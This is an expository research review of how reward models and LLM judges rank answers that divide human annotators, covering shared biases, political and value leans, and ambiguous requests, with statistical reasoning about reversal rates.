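On MultiPref, the reward model and the judge treated split pairs like pairs with an agreed preference. If they had registered the disagreement, they would have treated split pairs like agreed ties. The judge was slightly more decisive on the pairs that divided people most sharply. It could recognise a tie when people saw one, so a general tendency to avoid ties doesn't explain its verdicts. It also showed consistent preferences on split pairs, such as favouring answers that comply over answers that refuse. The HelpSteer2 results are less stark, with a somewhat smaller margin and fewer verdicts on split pairs as a whole, but the judge again treated the most sharply divided pairs like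 pairs with an agreed preference.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether a small margin predicts that people will disagree. They ranked pairs by margin, smallest first, and calculated the AUROC for finding sharply split pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On MultiPref, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.49 and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.40. The researchers' own Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on all labels. On HelpSteer2, every model that gives a single score had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.49.

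With 500 test pairs, of which perhaps 55 to 75 are sharply split, chance alone moves these figures by about 0.04. Only Nemotron's result is clearly different from guessing, and it is worse. Nemotron gave the sharply split pair the larger margin in 60% of comparisons with other pairs. Pairs that annotators agreed were ties probably lower all the figures a little, since they have the smallest margins and would be the first to trigger the warning.

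Training the Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's label, including dissenting votes, made it less confident across the board but no better at detecting splits. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 when annotators agreed on a preference, and from 0.66 to 0.58 when they agreed on a tie. To detect splits, the model would have to learn from the text alone which pairs will divide people, and then express this through the same margin that shows which answer is better. Reward models that predict a spread of scores as well as an average do better, with AUROCs of up to 0.65.

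### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Four votes give only a crude idea of how divided people are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments of every item for a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They chose 50 realistic chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. To get varied answers to each request, they sorted answers from many language models into 15 clusters and took one from each. People graded the resulting 750 answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs of answers. Almost 2,300 people took part, mostly from the United States, Britain or Canada.

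Six reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard then scored the same answers. Across all 750 answers, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with the average human grade. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of people's grades, which is highest when the grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5. The correlation fell to 0.29 on the 120 answers with the highest entropy, 0.23 on the top 90, 0.18 on the top 60 and close to zero on the top 30.

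The comparisons show a similar fall. The next table gives the correlation between each reward model's margin and the average human preference.

| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 325 most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Skywork, 27 billion, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

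The sixth model, QRM, had a correlation of only 0.05 to begin with. The smallest of the six followed human preferences best.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are less well calibrated where people disagree. The figures are consistent with that, but much of the fall in correlation could occur even if the models were equally good on every pair. On disputed pairs, votes for A and votes for B cancel out and leave an average near zero, so there is less variation in human preferences to predict, which lowers the correlation. For example, if a model's error is twice as large as the typical human preference, its correlation with people will be about 0.45. On pairs where human preferences are half as strong, the same error gives a correlation of about 0.24.

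The way of choosing the disputed pairs makes this worse. The measure of disagreement for comparisons is:

1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

It reaches its maximum of 0.5 both when the votes are evenly divided and when all 25 people say the two answers are equally good. The "most disputed" pairs can therefore include some that nobody disputes. When Jiang and colleagues instead picked the 325 pairs that most people called similar in quality, the correlation for Tulu 3 fell from 0.40 to 0.22, almost as far as on the disputed pairs. Similar quality may therefore account for most of the effect.

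In one of their checks, the correlation does not fall. This check counts an answer as more disputed when more people gave it a grade other than its most common one. The average correlation is 0.36 on the 120 most disputed answers and 0.38 on the top 30. With 30 answers, chance can move a correlation by about 0.19, so neither the 0.38 nor the near-zero correlation deserves much weight. The modest trend over larger sets is better evidence.

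Infinity-Chat compares each reward model with people, and *Diverging Preferences* examines one model at a time. Neither compares reward models with each other, so neither shows whether models confidently prefer the same response or different ones when annotators are split.

### Independent errors and shared leans

A simple model shows why this matters so much for reversals. Suppose that each pair has a true margin m, which is zero when people are evenly split. Every reward model sees m plus a random error of its own. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and one model's error is unrelated to another's. The chance that a model prefers A is then Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the chance that two models reverse each other is:

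2 Φ(m/s) (1 − Φ(m/s))

This is 0.50 when m is zero, 0.27 when m equals s, and 0.04 when m is 2s. If independent error were the only cause of reversals, they would be concentrated exactly where people disagree.

Now suppose that the models also share a lean, for example towards longer answers, and that both add 2s to the longer answer's margin. If A is the longer answer in a pair that divides people evenly, both models now give it an average margin of 2s, and the chance of a reversal drops from 0.50 to 0.04, even though people disagree as much as before. Reversals become most likely on pairs where people prefer the shorter answer by 2s, because the lean cancels that preference and leaves the order to chance.

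Two models could also lean in opposite directions, as they might on a political question if their base models have different biases. The table compares these possibilities. A positive margin means people prefer A, and the shared lean favours A.

| True margin | No lean | Shared lean of 2s | Opposite leans of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2s | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −s | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
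| s | 0.27 | under 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2s | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.50 |

You can't always tell from the overall reversal rate which of these is happening. In a rough stand-in for MultiPref, people split evenly on 39% of pairs and prefer one answer by 2s on the rest. If the models make only independent errors, two models reverse 22% of the pairs, and 88% of those reversals are on split pairs. If the models also share a lean that favours the better answer in half of the agreed pairs and the worse answer in the other half, the overall rate falls only to 17%, but split pairs supply just 10% of the reversals.

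The AUROC results suggest that leans of some kind are common. If reward models made only independent errors, a small margin would be a good sign that annotators were split. It would distinguish an evenly split pair from an agreed pair with a true margin of 2s about 86% of the time. Agreed ties also have a true margin of zero, so they would bring the AUROC closer to 0.5, but not below it. The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so something must be giving them large margins on pairs that divide people. A lean towards some feature of one answer would have this effect. Each AUROC is calculated from one model's margins, so it doesn't show whether other models share that lean or have the opposite one.

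### Signs of a shared lean in other systems

No published study seems to have directly measured how often reward models rank split pairs in opposite orders. The closest evidence comes from LLM judges, which do the same job by a different method. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured whether judges make mistakes on the same preference pairs, counting any departure from the dataset's label as a mistake. The average correlation between mistakes was 0.21 among ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) and 0.56 among three leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

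Part of that higher figure may come from bad labels, which make judges that answer correctly appear to share an error. The commercial judges matched about 92% of the RewardBench labels, so they had few real mistakes to outnumber these apparent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to a tenth of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open models, which make many more real mistakes.

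On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related preferences, the same commercial judges matched the label only 71% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. For two judges with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ, the reversal rate is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Here that is about 16%, compared with 41% if the errors were independent. Three companies' models therefore took the same side against the annotators far more often than expected by chance. This pattern is consistent with a shared lean, although the dataset's labels don't show whether people were divided on those pairs.

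Other studies also find that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or an architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI grader agreed with each other more than with human labels. The researchers list several possible reasons, including an overly literal reading of the instructions, a reluctance to award top grades and disagreement among the human raters, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

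Classifiers allow a more direct comparison, because some datasets record labels from both people and a group of models. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) trained 29 varied language models to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On one dataset, the share of models that didn't give the most common label correlated at about 0.2 with the share of people who didn't. On a second dataset, the correlation was between 0 and 0.1. Often, nearly all the models gave the same label to sentence pairs that people disagreed about.

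Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found something similar with eight image classifiers. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, all eight models gave the same label to 78% of the images that people disagreed about. That figure overstates the contrast between models and people, because about 50 people labelled each photograph and a single dissenting vote counted as disagreement. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as often on these images as on the ones people labelled unanimously (22% against 7%). The ratio was nearly the same for photographs of facial expressions (53% against 19%).

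Labelling a blurred photograph of a deer is very different from choosing between two essays, but these classifiers, like most reward models, learned from a single label per item. The results at least give us reason not to assume that reward models will disagree wherever people do.

### The test for values, ambiguity and style

For each of the three proposed causes, it therefore matters whether reward models err independently or lean the same way. A test would use pairs of answers that divide people evenly because of one cause alone. If two models' errors are independent, the models will rank about half of those pairs in opposite orders. If they do so for well below half, and both favour the same kind of answer, that indicates a shared lean. On a moral question the lean would be towards one side, on an underspecified request towards one reading, and on style towards something like length or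 lists. A rate above half means that the models lean in opposite directions, which independent errors can't produce.

Where the models share a lean, their reversals will be on pairs where most people prefer the answer the models lean against. A study that looks only at split pairs would miss these. Some of the data for a fuller test already exists. Skywork and Nemotron have both scored the same 500 MultiPref pairs, each of which has four human votes, so counting their reversals on split and agreed pairs would need no new annotation.

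## Contested moral and political questions

How often reward models rank answers to moral questions in opposite orders should depend largely on whether the models have similar leanings. Nobody seems to have compared how often this happens on contested-value prompts with how often it happens on ordinary ones. Existing studies mostly test each model separately, on material ranging from single words to full answers. Models can appear very different on one kind of material and similar on another.

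### One word at a time

In their 2025 experiment, Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Gemma scored about 256,000 replies, and each one built on Llama scored 128,000. Because this method, which the researchers call exhaustive token search, involves no sampling, it also identifies each model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

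The best-known result concerns two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. But both gave very low scores to some names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names occur mainly in the rejected answers of the training data, which would give both models the same bias, unrelated to the question.

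The models were compared with people using EloEverything, a website that shows volunteers two things with Wikipedia pages, such as sliced bread and a bike lane, and asks which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices. The ten reward models scored about 7,500 of the same items (the paper gives both 7,530 and 7,350) as answers to a reworded question about the greatest thing, person or concept. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the volunteers. Ignoring ties, two models put an average of 22.5% of pairs of items in opposite orders, and a model and the volunteers did so for 35.5%.

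The models therefore agree with one another far more than they would if their errors were independent. If each model's ranking were the human ranking plus unrelated noise, with scores that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.29 with people would imply a tau of only about 0.12 between models. The reversal rate of 22.5% is also not far above the 10% to 20% that changing the random seed can produce, though that range was measured on different material.

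Some of what the models share may come from the task. The volunteers saw pictures and could follow their own tastes, while the models scored answers to a question. Volunteers ranked "Universe" first, for example, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Other differences are harder to excuse, such as "Black people", which volunteers ranked around 200th and the models around 6,600th. Few of the items are matters of moral or political dispute, so the two taus indicate how far reward models agree in general, not on contested questions.

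### How much the base model explains

Christian and colleagues also asked why some pairs of models agree more than others. For the original one-word prompt, they regressed each pair's tau on four kinds of similarity: a shared base model, a shared developer, similar size and similar RewardBench rank. Each predicts agreement on its own. A shared base model accounts for 27% of the variance, according to their 2026 follow-up.

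When all four compete, closeness in rank takes nearly all the credit. The best regression keeps two terms, with a coefficient of 0.69 for closeness in rank and 0.05 for a shared base model, and it accounts for 80% of the variance. The researchers define closeness in rank as:

1 / (1 + difference in rank)

Tau is 0.5 for neighbours on the leaderboard and 0.09 for models ten places apart. It is about 0.35 higher for neighbours than for models that are far apart, while sharing a base model adds only 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points fewer reversals. The effect of the base model was not significant at the 5% level in the regression with all four terms.

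However, these ten models are a poor sample for separating the two explanations. The three large Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on the leaderboard, the six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th, and a small Gemma-based model ranked 31st. Any two models within three places of each other share a base-model family, so the rank term probably captures part of the base model's effect. If the regression also included each model's perfect agreement with itself, that would inflate both the rank coefficient and the 80%.

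### Agency and communion

The follow-up tests the base model's effect more directly. Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and gave them to ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They looked at how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad concerns, agency (individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "friends").

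Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On the "worst thing" prompts, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values. Cohen's d for the difference (the gap between two averages divided by the spread within each group) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings follow a bell curve, two rankings drawn at random, one from each family, would differ in the expected direction about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

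Both Llama-based and Gemma-based models favour communion words over agency words, but Gemma-based models do so more strongly. Of the ten tokens that Llama-based models scored highest, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

A second dictionary covers five moral concerns that are closer to politics, since its first version came from research on how liberal and conservative leaders speak. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference on care reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. If those three differences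 reflected values, they should have reversed too, so they probably reflect each model's tendency to rank certain words high whatever the question.

The difference between agency and communion exists before any preference training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already give different probabilities to these words as the next token. To compare the base models across their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers scored each token as follows, where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's:

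score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Each token's score is the logarithm of its probability in Llama minus the logarithm of its probability in Gemma, multiplied by the average of the two probabilities. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the difference of logarithms is, up to a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Multiplying by the average probability stops rare tokens from dominating. A token with a probability of 2% in Gemma and 30% in Llama scores 0.43, while one that goes from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost zero, despite a much larger difference of logarithms. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest in a comparison of two small models, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from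 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Whether preference data removes the difference

Christian and colleagues studied how preference data affects this difference by training matched reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma. With 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using a second source, Unified Feedback. More data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together.

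That number is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained with the largest amount of data. The Skywork data didn't narrow it at all.

The gap was also wide between two existing Generalizable Reward Models, which another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training includes a regularisation term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this could preserve its leanings too. No one has tested this by training the same models without the term. The reward models that ranked "love" and "freedom" first in 2025 are also of this type, so the most striking example of a base-model difference comes from a training method that may be unusually good at preserving such differences.

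### From single words to whole sentences

Even a large difference in how reward models score "freedom" and "love" wouldn't show whether a model scores arguments for gun control or assisted dying above arguments against them. A one-word answer contains no argument, the prompt mentions no dispute, and people on both sides of most political questions appeal to freedom. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers that one Gemma-based model would score highly, swapping tokens one at a time to raise the score. The results have similar themes to the one-word answers, but they are strings like "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which no chatbot would produce.

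Whole sentences are a better test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned several older datasets on morals and stereotypes into preference pairs and tested 27 models on them, including 16 dedicated reward models. The table shows how often the five models they studied most closely chose one kind of answer. The percentages in the last two columns are converted from the paper's log-odds.

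| Reward model | Action that follows a social norm | Sentence against a stereotype | Female pronoun over male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 91% | 49% | 27% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90% | 46% | 51% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 88% | 59% | 60% |
| Eurus, 7 billion | 95% | 45% | 65% |

The first column comes from short stories in which a character either follows a social norm or breaks it. The norm isn't in the prompt, so the models had to identify it. All five did so in at least 88% of pairs, which means no two can disagree on more than about 22%. But few people dispute these norms, so the result shows that reward models agree on norms that people also agree on.

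The pronoun test uses pairs of sentences about people in various occupations that are identical apart from "he" or "she". Skywork chose the female version in 27% of pairs and Eurus in 65%, so they disagreed on at least 38% of them. Neither version is obviously better, which makes the choice unusually sensitive to small leanings. It is also sensitive to the prompt, since an explicit instruction to complete the text changed between 9% and 32% of the models' choices and raised Skywork's share of female pronouns to 39%.

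Most of the figures in the middle column are near 50%, but they are averages in which opposite leanings cancel out. All five models favoured the stereotype on gender and the sentence against the stereotype on religion. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the alternative. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the sentence against it, so many pairs of models lean in opposite directions.

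Among the models with a RewardBench score, the seven that avoided racial stereotypes ranked highest. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez found no link with benchmark rank when they compared models within the same base-model family, and concluded that family is the better predictor. In the 2025 token search, rank had seemed to matter more. Families cluster on the leaderboard in both samples, so neither study settles which matters more, but the newer result is some evidence that base-model differences found with single words also appear with sentences.

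One apparent disagreement about stereotypes came mostly from how InternLM2 interpreted the task rather than from its values. Given a choice between a stereotypical sentence that fits the context and an irrelevant one, four of the five models chose the sentence that fits in 87% to 95% of pairs, while InternLM2 chose it in only 44%. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2's figure rose to about 87%. The stereotypes were the same in both versions, so without the instruction InternLM2 must have been scoring the sentences as something other than a continuation.

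### Leaning left

The evidence that reward models share a lean is clearer for political statements. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the few reward models that were public at the time, including UltraRM-13B. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for the test, each pair giving a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of one topic in a similar style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the difference was larger for larger models.

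The lean varied by topic. A regression on the three models' scores gives an overall effect of −0.516 (negative values indicate a left lean) and an adjustment for each topic. Adding the two gives about −1.4 for climate change and animal rights, −0.35 for immigration and +0.13 for taxation. Taxation is the only topic in the regression with a right-leaning sum, and its standard error is perhaps 0.12, so the true value could easily be zero. The regression also pools raw scores, so a model with a wide scale counts for more, and it doesn't show whether the three models differ on any topic.

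Two models can lean the same way on average and still disagree often. Suppose each prefers the left-leaning statement in 70% of pairs. If they prefer it in the same pairs, they never disagree. If their choices are independent, they disagree in 42% of pairs. The highest possible rate is 60%. Fulay and colleagues report average scores, not which statement each model chose in each pair, so their results show that the models lean the same way but not how often they disagree.

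To look for the source of the lean, they also trained reward models to score true statements high and false ones low, starting from Pythia, a family of base models with public training data. After they removed the little political content they found in the four datasets, the reward models still leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Simple word patterns might explain this for one dataset but not for the other three. A left lean evidently doesn't require labels from left-leaning annotators. The token searches make the base models a plausible source, but all 12 combinations used Pythia, so it's unclear from this experiment whether other families would lean differently.

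### Secular answers and the exceptions

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses full answers to questions that real users asked. It matches these questions to items from the World Values Survey, which asks people in over 100 countries about religion, family, politics and trust. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, reflecting opposite ends of the survey item, then rewrote both in 16 styles so that the researchers could separate a preference for a view from a preference for a style. Six models chose between the answers without any information about the user. Four were LLM judges, and only two, both from Skywork, were trained reward models.

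The six models largely agreed on five of the ten core items. They favoured answers that treated God as unimportant, put quality of life ahead of economic and physical security, and showed little national pride or deference to authority. They differed most on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

The models all favoured the secular side of the survey's main division, while about 54% of respondents fall on the traditional side. Any disagreements between the models and respondents should therefore occur mostly on questions where most people would choose the more religious or patriotic answer.

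The disagreement over abortion is the best direct evidence that models differ on a contested moral question, but it is not strong. Each item rests on one user question, no matter how many styles its answers come in. Ghate and colleagues also note that on abortion, the answer further from a given view was sometimes more neutral rather than opposed to it. Two models could therefore disagree because one favours answers that take a position and the other favours neutral answers, even if neither leans towards one side of the debate.

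### Whose opinions reward models match

Opinion surveys are another way to look for a common lean, because they show which groups hold which views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven older reward models score every option in 493 multiple-choice questions from American surveys. It used a softmax to convert the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100, like a poll result. It then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1.

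How closely a model matched people depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, the best model's match with respondents as a whole was 0.93 and the worst model's was 0.73. But the models largely matched the same groups better or worse. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups was 0.67 overall, 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

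This apparently strong evidence of a shared lean may be partly an effect of the softmax. If a model scores one of two options higher by 1, the softmax gives them 73% and 27%. If another model ranks them the same way but its scores are a tenth as large, the softmax gives about 52% and 48%. A model with small margins therefore seems to have evenly divided opinions, and it will best match the most divided groups.

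The order of the groups fits this explanation. The models matched people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative almost equally badly, and matched both Democrats and Republicans worse than independents. Seven models that gave nearly equal scores to every option could produce much the same order, even if they gave different answers their highest scores. So the correlation of 0.83 is weak evidence that reward models share a political position, and it doesn't conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found.

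Elle's tests of stereotypes don't have this problem, because they record only which option scores highest. UltraRM scored the stereotypical sentence highest in 46% of cases and the sentence that contradicted the stereotype highest in 35%. For a model called Beaver, each came first in 33% of cases and an irrelevant sentence came first in the rest. On questions where the context often doesn't support any answer, Beaver never scored "unknown" highest, while a small Pythia-based model did so very often. Some of these differences probably reflect ability, since a model that prefers irrelevant sentences a third of the time may not be able to interpret the text.

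### Whether to answer at all

People can also disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a request, and these disputes are common among the most divisive prompts. *Diverging Preferences* examined split pairs in MultiPref in which one answer complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused. An LLM judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of them and the refusal in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. When both answers refused, the judge usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help and seldom preferred one that said it could not comply at all. The judge clearly leaned towards compliance, but these results come from one judging method and don't show whether reward models lean the same way.

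Chatbots often differ on requests that set two values against each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave more than 300,000 such requests to twelve assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. One was about whether an internet company should charge poorer areas less, which sets social equity against business success. At least two assistants differed meaningfully in over 220,000 cases, and in over 70,000 some favoured a value that others opposed. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others.

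These figures are not comparable with a reversal rate. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice. Twelve assistants also make 66 pairs, so if each pair differed on only 2% of requests, independently of the others, at least one pair would differ on 74% of requests. Zhang and colleagues took the values from conversations with Claude and mainly used Claude models to grade the answers. An assistant's answer also depends on its developer's written rules and the rest of its training, as well as on any reward model, so two assistants could give opposite advice even if their developers' reward models ranked the two answers the same way.

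## Requests that can be read in several ways

*Diverging Preferences* uses the HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" to illustrate how an underspecified request divides people. PostgreSQL is a widely used database program. One answer describes the role, introducing a server that is "robust, scalable" and performs well. The other plays the role by printing the server's command prompt and waiting for input. A programmer who wants to practise database commands needs the second answer, while someone writing a light-hearted introduction to databases might want the first. Nothing in the prompt shows which of them wrote it, so anyone who scores the answers has to guess.

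Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, express this guess as a formula. The margin between two answers to an unclear prompt x is the average of their margins under each reading z, weighted by how likely that reading is:

margin(x) = Σ p(z | x) × margin(x, z)

Two reward models can favour different answers to an ambiguous request even when they agree about what makes a good answer to each reading. Suppose both score A 2 points above B if the user wants a description, and B 3 points above A if the user wants a simulation. One model in effect gives the description reading a probability of 70%, so its margin is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, which favours A. The other gives it 50%, so its margin is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which favours B.

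Real reward models have no separate step that estimates readings, and standard training doesn't combine them in exactly this way. The formula is still useful because it splits a model's error into two parts. If m and p are the true margins and probabilities, and m′ and p′ are the model's, then:

error in the margin ≤ Σ p(z | x) |m(z) − m′(z)| + Σ |m′(z)| |p(z | x) − p′(z | x)|

The first sum is the error in judging answers once the reading is known, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong reading. The gap between two models can be split the same way. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, which is the whole gap between 0.5 and −0.5.

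If the user adds "I want to practise typing commands", the second sum disappears, but a disagreement over values would remain in the first. For example, someone who asks about the bombing of Hiroshima can explain that they want a moral verdict and not a military history, but two reward models may still favour opposite verdicts. Adding the missing information is therefore the clearest way to distinguish disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement over values.

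How much disagreement underspecified requests could explain depends on what counts as underspecified. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five datasets, allowing several labels for each. It labelled only 1.9% as ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?" Another 18% lacked essential information, 19% asked for an opinion, and 76% were open-ended. Underspecification contributes to about a fifth of the split pairs in *Diverging Preferences*, but a definition that included open-ended queries would cover most of what people ask.

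### Choosing, covering or asking

A chatbot can respond to an unclear request by choosing one reading, covering several in one answer, or asking the user what they meant. For the database prompt, it could describe the server and then show the command prompt, or ask whether the user wants to type commands.

The usual way of collecting preferences undervalues clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that annotators judge only the next message, so a question earns no credit for the better answer it leads to. They simulate the user's reply and the chatbot's next answer, then count how many users end up with the answer they wanted. If four users mean four different things by the same request, a direct answer satisfies at most one of them. A question that leads to the right answer for three therefore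 scores higher, though all four might have marked it down for not answering. On short factual questions, training with these labels improved the match with users' expected answers by 4 to 5 points on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Two reward models could rank a clarifying question and a direct answer in opposite orders if one was trained on single messages and the other on whole exchanges. The reward in *When and What to Ask* (2026) strongly favors asking when information is missing. It gives −2 for answering before the chatbot has that information, −0.8 for a question that misses the point, and up to 1 for a question that covers everything missing. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) makes the choice depend on stated penalties, so the best response changes with how heavily a longer exchange is penalized. Users seldom say how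 patient they are, so a reward model also has to estimate that.

LLM judges seem to prefer responses that answer an unclear request over responses that ask for clarification. In *Diverging Preferences*, a judge graded three chatbots' responses to underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. Responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. These averages don't compare responses to the same prompt, so some of the gap could arise because the chatbots asked for clarification mainly when a prompt was too unclear to answer.

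The second test used WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts that a distributional reward model rated most divisive, eight had ambiguous tasks. A chatbot asked for clarification in six of these cases and lost in five of the six. If each outcome were a coin flip, there would be an 11% chance of at least five losses. One user wanted three Spanish translations of an odd and suggestive English phrase. The response that supplied them scored 8, while one that asked what the phrase meant scored 2. But the lower-scoring response also warned that a translation might be offensive, so its score may have been a penalty for the warning.

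Both results suggest a preference for answering. Judges that share this preference will agree with each other on these pairs. Neither test compares two judges' verdicts on the same pair or measures whether trained reward models share the preference.

Chatbots' behaviour is consistent with this bias towards direct answers. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 575 ambiguous factual questions. The models nearly always answered directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so at most about 5% of the time. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, but they did not measure rewards.

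Models may also fill in missing information in similar ways. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different users. Gemini rated them most suitable for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.65 for age but only 0.28 for income, so the finding on income is weak. If reward models make the same assumptions about users, they will seldom rank answers to vague requests in opposite orders, even if their shared ranking serves other users badly.

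### Adding the missing context

Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models can judge answers by a particular reading of a request when that reading is stated. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts, so that a different answer is better in each context. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the user wants nutritional facts and history in one context and the effect on the food industry in the other. Without a context, no model can do much better than chance. Adding a one-sentence criterion raised accuracy from 52.3% to 87.6% for UltraRM and from 51.0% to 86.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral. A longer story about the user's situation helped less, raising accuracy to 77.3% and 74.9%, respectively.

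With the criterion, the two models are wrong on 12.4% and 13.3% of pairs, so they can rank at most 25.7% of pairs in opposite orders. Without it, that rate could be anything from about 1% to 97%, so we can't conclude that the criterion lowered it. If both models had assumed the same reading, they would have agreed on almost every pair without the criterion. Adding it would then have raised the rate of disagreement, provided their remaining errors were independent. Counting the disagreements in the two models' existing scores would show whether the rate fell.

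A reward model may also ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and added an instruction to prefer bad answers. UltraRM still scored the answer people had originally chosen higher 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. If two models still rank answers in opposite orders after the request is explained, the cause could therefore be a difference in values or a model that barely responds to the explanation. Researchers first need to check that each model changes its ranking when the explanation clearly requires it.

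The gain was small on ordinary requests. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context for each Chatbot Arena pair, the accuracy of both reward models rose by less than 2 points. Accuracy rose by more than 8 points when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the person had chosen, but such a context can reveal the choice. The first gain may have been small because few choices depended on a missing detail, or because GPT-4 often guessed that detail wrong.

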